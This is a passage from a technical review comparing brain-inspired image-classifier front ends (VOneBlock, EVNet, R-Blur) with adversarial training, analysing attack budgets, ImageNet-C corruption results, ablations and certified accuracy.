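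Adding the VOneBlock to the front of the AlexNet and CORnet-S networks also improved their accuracy under attack, so the effect is not limited to ResNet-50.

### Why the two defenses nearly tie

VOneResNet50's accuracy under each attack shows how much the tie depends on the budgets:

| Norm | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (1/1020 and 1/255) | 61.9% | 30.3% |
| L2 (0.15 and 0.6) | 65.3% | 44.3% |
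| L1 (40 and 160) | 64.2% | 40.4% |
| Average | 63.8% | 38.3% |

VOneResNet50 and the adversarially trained network nearly tie on average because VOneResNet50 does better at very small budgets and worse at slightly larger ones. At the smaller budgets, its average accuracy is higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean pictures (62.4%), which an attack can hardly raise. To reach 52.3% over all six attacks, the adversarially trained network must therefore have averaged at least 42% at the larger budgets, about 4 points above VOneResNet50.

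The win also depends on the 2019 checkpoint's low clean accuracy. A comparison with Reznik and colleagues' ResNet-101 would probably have shown little or no advantage.

Dapello and colleagues report that, at any given accuracy, VOneResNet50 withstands perturbations about four times as large as an ordinary ResNet-50 does. Its accuracy curve has roughly the same shape but lies further to the right on a logarithmic budget axis. ResNet-50 tolerates so little perturbation that four times as much is still very little. Its accuracy is 0.8% at 1/255, and VOneResNet50's falls to nearly zero at about 4/255.

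A fourfold shift makes the biggest difference in exactly the range the team tested, which starts where ordinary networks begin to fail and ends at four times that budget, where they have failed almost completely. Both networks would keep most of their accuracy at much smaller budgets and lose all of it at much larger ones. The tested budgets were sensible for comparing ordinary networks, but they make the VOneBlock look better against adversarial training than it is. The adversarially trained network keeps 34% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, slightly more than VOneResNet50 keeps at a quarter of that budget.

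### Corruption results by type

On ImageNet-C, VOneResNet50 is on average only 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but it is much more accurate on some types of corruption and much less accurate on others. Each figure below is an average over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | Noise-augmented | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
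| Gaussian noise | 29.6% | 23.6% | 61.6% | 34.6% |
| Shot noise | 27.9% | 22.3% | 60.7% | 33.4% |
| Impulse noise | 24.5% | 14.8% | 59.9% | 31.9% |
| Defocus blur | 38.8% | 24.4% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Glass blur | 26.1% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 35.7% |
| Motion blur | 37.9% | 33.2% | 46.0% | 37.4% |
| Zoom blur | 34.5% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Snow | 30.1% | 29.5% | 47.7% | 25.2% |
| Frost | 36.7% | 31.2% | 52.2% | 36.8% |
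| Fog | 43.6% | 8.4% | 54.9% | 30.1% |
| Brightness | 66.8% | 54.1% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Low contrast | 38.8% | 10.2% | 49.3% | 28.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 44.8% | 48.4% | 52.7% | 48.7% |
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 58.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |

VOneResNet50 gains most on pixelation (16.3 points) and glass blur (9.6), and gains between 5 and 7.4 points on each of the three kinds of noise. It loses 13.5 points on fog, 10.3 on low contrast and more than 4 each on snow and brightness. Leaving out pixelation would reduce its average gain to 0.2 points, while leaving out fog and low contrast would raise it to 3.3. The average gain is therefore a poor predictor of how the network would do on any particular kind of damage.

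Adversarial training and the VOneBlock both help with glass blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, and both do worst on fog and low contrast. Adversarial training has larger losses, at 35.2 points on fog and 28.6 on low contrast. It also lowers accuracy on all three kinds of noise, while the VOneBlock raises it. The noise-augmented network beats VOneResNet50 on everything except pixelation and JPEG compression, so its advantage extends well beyond the noise it trained on.

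### What each component contributes

Dapello and colleagues retrained the network six times, each time removing or altering one part of the VOneBlock. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the full VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Six attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
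| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise accounts for most of the resistance to attack. Without it, accuracy under attack is 20.5%, only 4.1 points above the ordinary ResNet-50's. At the L∞ budget of 1/255, accuracy without noise is about 1%, practically the same as the ordinary network's.

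On balance, the noise slightly hurts accuracy on corrupted images. Removing it raises accuracy by 12 points on fog and 10 on low contrast, which would cancel almost all of VOneResNet50's losses on both. This is probably because low contrast weakens the filters' responses, and noise proportional to √R shrinks more slowly than the response R, so a faint signal is harder to separate from the noise. But removing the noise also lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on glass blur and by 4 each on pixelation and JPEG compression.

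When the team added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of VOneResNet50's total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. The fixed filters and the noise together therefore improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The team also trained the network with noise but switched it off during both the attack and the classification. More than half of the gain under attack remained. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training, where later layers become less sensitive to small changes because they have to work with unreliable responses. The rest comes from the noise present during the attack.

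The noise does not have to match the statistics of real neurons closely. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, replaced it with Gaussian noise of constant size, set to match the average response, and the network was only marginally less robust on ImageNet. They also found that the VOneBlock protects a network differently from adversarial training. Adversarial training keeps the responses to slightly altered versions of a picture close together. In VOneResNet50 these responses spread out, but the spread caused by the noise hides small perturbations.

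Realistic filters seem to matter more for corruptions than for attacks. In the table above, drawing filter parameters uniformly instead of from the measured distributions makes no clear difference under attack but lowers accuracy on corruptions by 1.1 points. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested this further in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They trained noise-free networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 categories. Average accuracy over the 15 corruption types was about 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 21.8% with uniformly drawn filters and 23.9% with filters drawn from the measured distributions.

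The network with realistic filters beat the one with uniform filters on every corruption type. It was slightly better than the ordinary network on fog and only 0.4 points worse on low contrast, which fits the view that noise causes most of the damage on these two corruptions. The gain is small in absolute terms, but a front end can apparently improve accuracy on corruptions without noise. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports that adding a simulated retina in front of the VOneBlock increases this gain.

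### How strong was the attack?

Noisy defenses have often failed under better attacks, and conference reviewers of Dapello and colleagues' paper raised this concern. One pointed out that steps of ε/32 are small enough for an attack to get stuck, that 10 gradient samples may be too few for such heavy noise, and that PGD was the only attack. Averaging more gradients did strengthen the attack, lowering VOneResNet50's score at the L∞ budget of 1/255 from 36.4% with one gradient per step to 30.3% with 10.

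The published version included further checks, most of them at this same budget:

- On 500 pictures, with a better step size of ε/8 and 128 gradients per step, accuracy fell from 29.15% to 26.0%.
- Raising the number of steps from 64 to 1,000, with 16 gradients per step, lowered accuracy by only another half a point.
- Restarting the attack from 5 to 10 random points did not help.
- With the noise switched off, an attack that searches along the boundary between categories gave nearly the same accuracy as PGD at both L∞ budgets.

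Accuracy also fell to zero as the budget grew, and many-step attacks beat single-step ones, so the network shows neither of those signs of gradient masking. The reported 30.3% is probably a few points too high, but given these checks, at least part of the gain over the ordinary network's 0.8% is probably real. The reviewer who had raised the objections accepted Dapello and colleagues' paper but remained "somewhat skeptical". The meta-review called the network only "marginally more robust" to image distortions, which is fair for a gain of 1.2 points.

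Dapello, Feather and colleagues attacked VOneResNet50 again in 2021, with steps of ε/8 and eight gradients per step. Accuracy again fell smoothly to zero, and neither more gradients nor restarts made a significant difference. This supports the earlier result, although the two teams shared several members.

### Later tests by other groups

Two independent groups tested the VOneBlock in 2023, and both found it far behind adversarial training. Shah and Raj put it in front of a wide 18-layer ResNet and attacked the model with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Their L∞ budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.008, about half to twice the larger budget in the 2020 comparison. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested a small three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at the standard 8/255, using 20-step PGD with 10 averaged gradients.

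| Test | Ordinary network | VOneBlock | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues, ImageNet, six attacks | 16.4% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Shah and Raj, ImageNet | 0.1% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Shah and Raj, Ecoset | 0.8% | 16.1% | 47.5% |
| Su and Kempe, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 0% | 9.5% | 31.5% |

In Shah and Raj's results, the tie disappears quickly as the budgets rise, but they drew the noise once and used it for every picture, so the attacker knew it exactly. This removes any protection from fresh noise during the attack and probably makes the VOneBlock look weaker than it would in its intended form. On ImageNet, the VOneBlock was more accurate than adversarial training on both clean pictures (68.7% against 61.3%) and corrupted ones (35.8% against 34.2%).

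Su and Kempe kept the noise random, so their test is closer to the original design. The VOneBlock network and the adversarially trained one had almost equal clean accuracy (58.7% and 58.1%), but under PGD the VOneBlock network scored slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. Su and Kempe attribute the near tie reported in 2020 to attacks at one-sixteenth of the standard strength. That fraction is correct for the L∞ budget of 1/1020, since the usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255, but the other L∞ budget was a quarter of the standard.

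In the same study, ordinary PGD lowered the VOneBlock network to 9.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack's version for randomized models left it at 27.6%, so AutoAttack was the weaker attack on this network. AutoAttack left the adversarially trained network at 26.2%, so its results alone would misleadingly put the VOneBlock network slightly ahead. Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the fair comparison uses the lowest figure for each network, which is 9.5% for the VOneBlock network and 26.2% for the adversarially trained one.

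Su and Kempe also replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed set of wavelet filters that uses no measurements from monkeys, followed by constant Gaussian noise. At one noise level, this network reached 56.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 20.7% under PGD. Its robust accuracy was more than twice the VOneBlock's, though its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. It was still well behind adversarial training. The result weakens the case that the details of V1 make a noisy front end robust, although the VOneBlock may have been at a disadvantage because its default settings were designed for much larger pictures.

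Constant Gaussian noise in Su and Kempe's VOneBlock gave at most 0.05% accuracy under PGD, but it worked well for Dapello, Feather and colleagues. The amount of noise may explain the conflict. With Su and Kempe's settings, the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.76 in every channel, more than twice that of the largest constant noise they tried (0.35). Their experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the kind of noise from the effect of its size.

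## EVNets: the same comparison across twelve budgets

The VOneBlock applies its simulated cortex directly to the pixels. In primates, the signal first passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays it to the cortex. Piper and colleagues built a fixed model of these two stages, the SubcorticalBlock, and placed it in front of a slightly modified VOneBlock and a ResNet-50. They call the result an EVNet (Early Vision Network). They also added larger budgets to the six attacks of the 2020 comparison, for a total of twelve, which makes their paper a better test of how such front ends compare with adversarial training.

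### Inside the SubcorticalBlock

The block has two parallel pathways, named after two types of cell in the LGN. P cells respond to color and fine detail, and M cells respond to coarser differences in brightness. The P pathway has three channels, which compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow, while the M pathway has one channel, which ignores color. Each pathway applies four operations.

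Light adaptation comes first:

x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

where x̄ is the average of all the numbers in the picture. Doubling the brightness of the whole picture doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same. The team first tried a local average, but their parameter search kept widening the averaging window until it covered nearly the whole picture.

Next come center-surround filters, which add up the light in a small central spot and subtract light from a wider area around it:

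w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − (k_s/k_c) · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the center and the surround, and k_s/k_c is the surround's strength relative to the center's. In the model, a picture 224 pixels wide spans 7 degrees, so the P cells' center radius is about 1.5 pixels and their surround radius is about 7.

The third operation, contrast normalization, divides each filter response by a measure of the contrast nearby:

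x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

where x_DoG is the filter response, ∗ w_CN means a weighted average over the neighborhood, and c₅₀ and n set the strength of the effect. For P cells the search set both c₅₀ and n to 1. If the responses in a region all have size 3, each becomes 3/4, or 0.75. Doubling them to 6 gives 6/7, or 0.86, so twice the contrast raises the output by only 14%.

Finally, the block adds Gaussian noise. The VOneBlock then adds its own, and the team scaled the two sources so that the variance of the final responses about equals their mean, as in VOneNet. They matched the responses to spike counts over 50 milliseconds instead of 25, which raises the target for an average response from 0.324 spikes to 0.655. At that level, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.24 times the response, compared with 1.76 times in the original VOneNet. The lower relative noise may be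 one reason why the VOneResNet50 they retrained with the same settings has 72.9% clean accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the original.

The team tuned the block to match six average properties of real LGN cells, such as the size of the center and how strongly the surround suppresses the response, and not for robustness. After a search of 640 trials, the match is uneven. The P cells' center radius is 0.041 degrees against a target of 0.042, but their excitation radius (the stimulus size that produces their strongest response) is 0.094 degrees against a target of 0.236.

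### Accuracy at each budget

Piper and colleagues followed the 2020 protocol of 64-step PGD on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Under L∞ attacks, the two brain-inspired networks scored as follows:

| L∞ budget | VOneResNet50 | EVNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 72.9% | 70.4% | −2.5 |
| 1/1020 | 62.6% | 62.7% | +0.1 |
| 1/255 | 30.4% | 38.8% | +8.4 |
| 4/255 | 1.2% | 3.0% | +1.8 |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

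Nearly all of the EVNet's advantage is at 1/255, where VOneResNet50's accuracy is falling fastest. The EVNet's accuracy there is 38.8%. By interpolation on a logarithmic budget axis, VOneResNet50 falls to that level at about 0.7/255, so the EVNet tolerates a perturbation roughly 1.4 times as large. This shift, like the larger one from the VOneBlock, helps on the steep part of the curve and hardly at all at 4/255.

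The paper's text gives the L2 budgets as 0.15, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, but its results table lists 0.15, 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6. The table is more likely to be right, because its budgets rise by a factor of four each time, as the L∞ and L1 budgets do. The two smallest budgets are the same in both lists, so only the two largest are uncertain.

The EVNet's lead over VOneNet is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the first version of the paper, VOneNet had the higher average accuracy under attack, and Piper and colleagues discussed the EVNet's "slight decrease in adversarial robustness" as an open question. Before the final version, they retuned the SubcorticalBlock, which lowered the EVNet's clean accuracy from 71.7% to 70.4%, and changed the attack from 16 large steps to 64 small ones. Either change could have reversed the order. Adding a simulated retina therefore does not reliably improve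 resistance to attack, and whether it helps seems to depend on the block's exact settings or on the attack.

### How the choice of budgets sets the ranking

The adversarially trained baseline is again the 2019 checkpoint from MadryLab's *robustness package*. Piper and colleagues report its accuracy under attack only as an average over all twelve attacks. That average is 31.3%, compared with 28.3% for the EVNet and 26.1% for VOneResNet50. The order is reversed on clean images, where the baseline scores 62.4%, the EVNet 70.4% and VOneResNet50 72.9%.

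The six weaker attacks account for almost all of the brain-inspired networks' averages. For L∞ attacks, the EVNet's accuracies at the four budgets add up to 104.5 points, of which 101.5 come from the two smaller budgets. VOneResNet50 gets 93.0 of its 94.2 points from the same two budgets.

An estimate for all three norms is possible because other tests cover the six weaker attacks. Dapello and colleagues measured 52.3% for the 2019 checkpoint and 51.1% for the original VOneResNet50, whose L∞ accuracies are within a point of the retrained network's. For the EVNet, the closest figure is 53.9%, from a variant with one extra connection whose accuracies at the two smaller L∞ budgets are within 0.1 points of the full network's. An average over twelve attacks is the mean of the two halves, so the stronger half is twice the overall average minus the weaker half:

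| Network | All twelve attacks | Six weaker (approximate) | Six stronger (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 31.3% | 52% | 10% |
| EVNet | 28.3% | 54% | 3% |
| VOneResNet50 | 26.1% | 51% | 1% |

The EVNet probably leads by a point or two on the weaker attacks and trails by about seven on the stronger ones. It would have ranked first in a comparison limited to the budgets used in 2020.

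Most of adversarial training's lead comes from a single attack. A 3-point lead in the average over twelve attacks is a total of 36 points, and about 31 of those come from the L∞ attack at a budget of 4/255, where the adversarially trained checkpoint keeps about 34% accuracy and the EVNet keeps 3.0%. Without this attack, the two averages would be within about half a point of each other, although 4/255 is the standard ImageNet budget.

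Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found a similar problem when they tested L∞-trained networks against L2 attacks: the training appeared to help or hurt depending on which budgets they looked at. They therefore proposed rules for choosing budgets before averaging. At the smallest budget, a network adversarially trained for that budget should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean pictures. The largest budget should greatly reduce even an adversarially trained network's accuracy, or change the pictures enough to confuse people. Budgets double from one to the next. For L∞ attacks on 100 ImageNet categories, this gave six budgets from 1/255 to 32/255.

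Adversarial training would beat the EVNet on that set of budgets, even if we set every unknown value in the EVNet's favor. Accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the EVNet has at most 38.8% at 2/255, at most 3.0% at 8/255 and 0% at 32/255. Its average is therefore at most 13.9%. The 2019 checkpoint has about 34%, 13% and 2% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and at least 34% at the two smaller budgets, so its average is at least 19.5% even if it gets nothing right at 32/255. Piper and colleagues' range includes 1/1020, a quarter of Kang and colleagues' smallest budget, and the EVNet gets 60% of its L∞ points there.

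Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against budget would avoid this dependence. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends such curves as the standard way to compare classifiers, because rankings at a single budget depend heavily on the budget chosen. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) bases its evaluation method on the curve, using attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each picture. Sorting the pictures by the size of that perturbation gives the accuracy at every budget. Piper and colleagues' results include four points on each brain-inspired network's L∞ curve, the last at zero accuracy. Plotting the adversarially trained network's curve beside these would have shown where the curves cross.

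### Corruptions and changes of style

On ImageNet-C, the first version of the paper gives these accuracies by category, for the EVNet with 71.7% clean accuracy:

| Corruption category | Ordinary ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 31.9% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| Average over 15 types | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.5% |

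"Weather" here means snow, frost and fog, because the averages in the last row work out only if changes in brightness count as digital. The EVNet loses 4.2 points on weather and gains 9.2 on noise. The three noise types account for about two thirds of its overall 2.7-point gain.

Fog brightens a picture and flattens its contrast, so light adaptation and contrast normalization might help with it. The team tested this by removing one component at a time and retraining. Removing contrast normalization lowered accuracy on weather by 2.6 points, so that stage does help. Removing light adaptation raised accuracy on weather by 0.8 points but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by 3.9. Moving all the noise to the VOneBlock raised accuracy on weather by 1.8 points and clean accuracy by 1.2, but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by 1.8. Removing the M cells changed almost nothing.

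The final version repeats the main comparison on two other networks, EfficientNet-B0 (a compact convolutional network) and CORnet-Z (a small one loosely modeled on the visual cortex). In both, the front end helps most with noise and hurts on weather. It also lowers their clean accuracy by more than the roughly 5 points a ResNet-50 loses.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Weather | All corruptions | Six weaker attacks |
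|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1% | 18.7% | 29.1% | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| with EVNet front end | 61.4% | 30.7% | 24.3% | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| CORnet-Z | 53.2% | 6.4% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| with EVNet front end | 44.7% | 20.0% | 11.6% | 21.3% | 31.1% |

Piper and colleagues also tested the models on pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as cartoons, sketches and paintings, which they call domain shifts. In the first version, average accuracy over five such datasets was 33.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 37.1% for VOneResNet50 and 38.7% for the EVNet. The largest gain was on pictures converted to drawings, from 20.9% to 33.5%, but there was no gain on a collection of real sketches.

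### The aggregate score

The paper's headline figure is a Robustness Score, the unweighted average of accuracy over the attacks, over the corruptions and over the domain shifts. Piper and colleagues report that the EVNet scores 9.3 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of that gain comes from the attacks. The ordinary network scores 16.4% on the weaker six attacks and practically zero on the other six, so it averages about 8% over all twelve, which puts the EVNet's gain there at about 20 points. Because the score averages three accuracies, this adds nearly 7 of the 9.3 points. Domain shifts add a little under 2 points and corruptions about 1.

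The EVNet also beats adversarial training on this score, although it does worse on attacks. It scores about 36%, based on the first version's figures for corruptions and domain shifts, while adversarial training scores 34.4%. VOneResNet50 scores about 34.5%, level with adversarial training.

The EVNet leads because it is about 9 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on corruptions, which outweighs its 3-point deficit on attacks. The adversarially trained network averages 34.4% across the three tests and scores 31.3% on attacks, so its accuracies on corruptions and domain shifts add up to 71.9%. Dapello and colleagues measured 32.3% on corruptions for the same checkpoint, which leaves nearly 40% for domain shifts, slightly more than the EVNet scores.

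The result still depends on the weak attacks. If the attack component included only accuracy at the L∞ budget of 4/255, adversarial training would score about 35% and the EVNet about 28%.

### Removing the V1 stage

Piper and colleagues also trained a version without the VOneBlock, in which the SubcorticalBlock feeds the ResNet-50 directly. Its Robustness Score is almost the same as the full EVNet's. Under the six weaker attacks, the variants compare as follows:

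| Variant | Six weaker attacks | L∞ 1/1020 | L∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVNet with an extra connection past the V1 stage | 53.9% | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| EVNet without the VOneBlock | 51.8% | 62.2% | 34.3% |
| EVNet without subcortical noise | 48.5% | 60.5% | 28.2% |

Removing the whole simulated cortex lowers the score by about 2 points. Removing only the SubcorticalBlock's noise lowers it by about 5, even though the team strengthened the VOneBlock's noise to compensate. Noise in four channels near the input seems to protect the network better than noise in 512 channels one stage later. This agrees with the 2020 tests, in which noise accounted for most of VOneNet's resistance to attack.

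The EVNet results are harder to reconcile with the idea that resemblance to V1 makes a network robust. In the final version, VOneNet predicts the responses of recorded V1 neurons better than the EVNet does, but the EVNet is more robust. The EVNet is closer to V1 on other measures, especially in how a cell's response weakens when a pattern extends beyond the cell's preferred area. So whether the more brain-like network is also the more robust one depends on the measure of resemblance.

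### Combining the front end with PRIME

An EVNet trained with PRIME, a data augmentation method that Modas, Rade and colleagues introduced in *PRIME* (2021), has the highest score in the paper. PRIME randomly filters the spatial frequencies of training pictures, warps their shapes and changes their colors. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) explains that the method applies several chains of these changes to a picture and blends the results. The aim is to cover a wide variety of ordinary damage without imitating any particular test corruption.

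PRIME is not adversarial training, because it never attacks the network to find the most harmful change. So training a network with both PRIME and the EVNet front end does not show whether brain-inspired components add anything to adversarial training. Other researchers have examined that question separately.

| Network | Robustness Score |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 36.5% |
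| EVNet with PRIME | 42.7% |

A ResNet-50 with PRIME and no special defense against attacks beats the adversarially trained network on this score, which confirms that the score depends little on resistance to attacks at the standard budget. Both PRIME networks trained for 50 extra epochs, so the comparison between them is fair, but the longer training could explain part of their lead over networks without PRIME.

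The improvements from the front end and PRIME partly overlap, although Piper and colleagues call them additive. The front end adds 9.3 points to an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 6.2 to one trained with PRIME, about a third less. The overlap is probably largest on corruptions, which PRIME was designed to handle.

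## Retina-inspired blurring, sampling and repeated glimpses

VOneNets and EVNets process every part of a picture in the same detail, whereas human eyes pick up fine detail and full color only in the fovea, an area of the retina that covers less than 1% of the visual field. Peripheral vision is blurred and weak in color, so people move their eyes to see different parts of a scene in detail. Several defenses imitate this by degrading a picture away from a chosen fixation point, or by combining several glimpses of it.

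The main example is R-Blur (Retina Blur). Shah and Raj built it to test the idea that constantly seeing blurred surroundings teaches people not to rely on textures and other fine patterns, which adversarial perturbations can exploit.

### How R-Blur alters a picture

R-Blur changes the picture before it reaches the network. It starts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125, or 32 brightness levels. It then measures each pixel's distance from the fixation point (x_f, y_f):

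e = max(|x − x_f|, |y − y_f|) / W

where W is the width of the visual field, here 224 pixels. Pixels at equal distance form a square around the fixation point, which makes the later blurring faster to compute.

The next step turns distance into acuity, an estimate of how sharp vision is at that pixel. For color vision it is

D(e) = max[Laplace(e; 0.12), Cauchy(e; 0.30)]

Both curves peak at the fixation point. The Laplace curve falls steeply and sets the acuity near it, while the Cauchy curve has long tails that keep acuity above zero at the edges. Gray vision follows a different rule because the retina's color-blind rods serve peripheral vision. Its acuity is 0.12 · (1 − D), with a slightly narrower D, so it is lowest at the fixation point and rises toward 0.12 farther out.

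R-Blur then makes a color copy and a gray copy of the noisy picture and blurs each with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation, in pixels, is

s = 0.05 · W · (1 − acuity)

The color copy stays sharp at the fixation point, and its blur grows to about 10.9 pixels at the far edge. The gray copy is blurred by at least 9.9 pixels everywhere, since its acuity never exceeds 0.12. The final picture averages the two copies, weighted by their acuities, so colors fade with distance as the gray copy gets more of the weight.

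A "viewing distance" setting widens the sharp region. In Shah and Raj's tests, it was a 48-pixel-wide square covering about 5% of the picture. During training, they picked a random fixation point for every group of 32 pictures. At test time, they used five fixation points per picture, chosen with DeepGaze-III, a model that predicts where people look. After each choice, they masked the surrounding area so the next point would fall elsewhere. The classifier processed all five versions of the picture, and they averaged its output scores.

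### R-Blur against fast adversarial training

Shah and Raj gave R-Blur the same 25-step Auto-PGD test as the VOneBlock, on 2,000 ImageNet and 1,130 Ecoset images. They trained their adversarial baseline with the fast, one-step method, which changed each pixel by at most 0.008, or about two brightness levels.

| Network | ImageNet: attacks | ImageNet: corruptions | ImageNet: clean | Ecoset: attacks | Ecoset: corruptions | Ecoset: clean |
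|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% | 0.8% | 39.4% | 71.2% |
| VOneBlock | 11.9% | 35.8% | 68.7% | 16.1% | 40.7% | 72.0% |
| R-Blur | 17.2% | 39.0% | 60.5% | 23.8% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.3% | 47.5% | 38.5% | 61.1% |

On ImageNet, R-Blur loses 9.8 points of clean accuracy and adversarial training loses 9.0, while adversarial training scores 26 points higher under attack. This is contrary to the usual argument for brain-inspired front ends, which is that they lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training. On Ecoset, R-Blur does lose less, at 7.9 points compared with 10.1. The VOneBlock loses only 1.6 points on ImageNet, and its average over the three ImageNet columns (38.8%) is practically the same as R-Blur's (38.9%).

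The figures under attack appear to be averages over several budgets, because R-Blur's accuracy at the largest budget alone is much lower. On ImageNet, accuracy at each L∞ budget was as follows:

| L∞ budget | Ordinary ResNet | VOneBlock | R-Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

So R-Blur fails almost completely at half the standard ImageNet budget. If the adversarially trained network's 43.5% is a plain average over these three budgets, its accuracy at 0.008 is at least 8%. That minimum assumes the network loses no clean accuracy at the two smaller budgets, so the true figure is probably several times higher. Fast training is also one of the weaker forms of adversarial training, so training with a many-step attack would probably widen the gap.

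R-Blur does much better when there are fewer categories to confuse. At a perturbation size of 0.008, its accuracy is 57% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Ecoset-10, a ten-category subset of Ecoset, but only 6% on the full Ecoset. Results on ten categories are therefore weak evidence of how a retinal defense will do on ImageNet.

R-Blur's main advantage over adversarial training is on corrupted images, where it scores 4.8 points higher on ImageNet and 7.1 points higher on Ecoset. Its advantage over an ordinary network grows as the corruption gets more severe. On ImageNet, R-Blur is about a point worse than the ordinary network at the mildest level (52% against 53%) and 10 points better at the most severe (23% against 13%). Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the test because R-Blur uses both, but 7 of the remaining 17 corruption types are other kinds of noise or blur, so some of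 the gain may come from training on similar corruptions.

### Could a stronger attack do better?

Blurring and color loss are smooth operations, so the attack's gradients pass through all of R-Blur. Shah and Raj fixed the noise in advance, as they did for the VOneBlock. They also computed the fixation points on the clean images, so the attack could not move them. This probably matters little, because five preset fixation points protect the network just as well as predicted ones.

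Further checks support the results. AutoAttack lowered R-Blur's ImageNet accuracy by at most 3 points at any budget, and attacks with more than 25 steps gained almost nothing. The network kept 52% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients as though R-Blur were absent, and about 19% when the attacker used the true gradients, so the true gradients are clearly useful. Averaging ten gradients per step made no difference, but this is a weak check if the noise stayed fixed, because all ten gradients would then be the same.

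Shah and Raj also suggest that better fixation points could recover most of the lost clean accuracy. They tried 49 fixation points on each picture and counted the picture as correct if the network labeled it correctly from any of them. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 percentage points, to about the level of the ordinary network. But a real gaze model would recover less, because this scoring uses the correct label to choose the fixation point and gives the network 49 chances.

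### Certified accuracy

An attack can show only that a network is vulnerable. A certificate gives a guarantee in the other direction, that no perturbation smaller than some radius can change the answer. Shah and Raj used randomized smoothing, which obtains such a guarantee by classifying many noisy copies of a picture and taking the most common label. If that label has probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 length below

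r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.125 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.29. The test estimates p from 100,000 noisy copies and gives a guarantee that holds with at least 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly with a guarantee at least that large.

R-Blur was compared with a network trained on Gaussian noise alone, using 200 test pictures from each dataset. Both networks trained with noise of 0.125. When tested with the same amount of noise, the noise-trained network had slightly higher certified accuracy than R-Blur. With twice as much noise, R-Blur did better, by more than 10 points on ImageNet at a radius of about 1. With so few pictures, a gap of that size is suggestive but not conclusive. A version of R-Blur trained without noise kept more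 than half of the full version's certified accuracy, so blur and color loss give some protection of their own.

The guarantee covers a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, while the R-Blur network in the attack tests classifies five views with one fixed noise pattern. An L2 radius of 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, also changes each pixel's color values by only about two thirds of a brightness level. The test still makes it unlikely that R-Blur's apparent robustness at small attack budgets is due only to weak attacks. Adversarial training was not part of the comparison, so the result does not narrow R-Blur's gap to it.

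### Noise contributes most

To find out which parts of R-Blur matter, Shah and Raj removed or replaced them one at a time and attacked each version on Ecoset-10 at a budget of 0.008.

| Version | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
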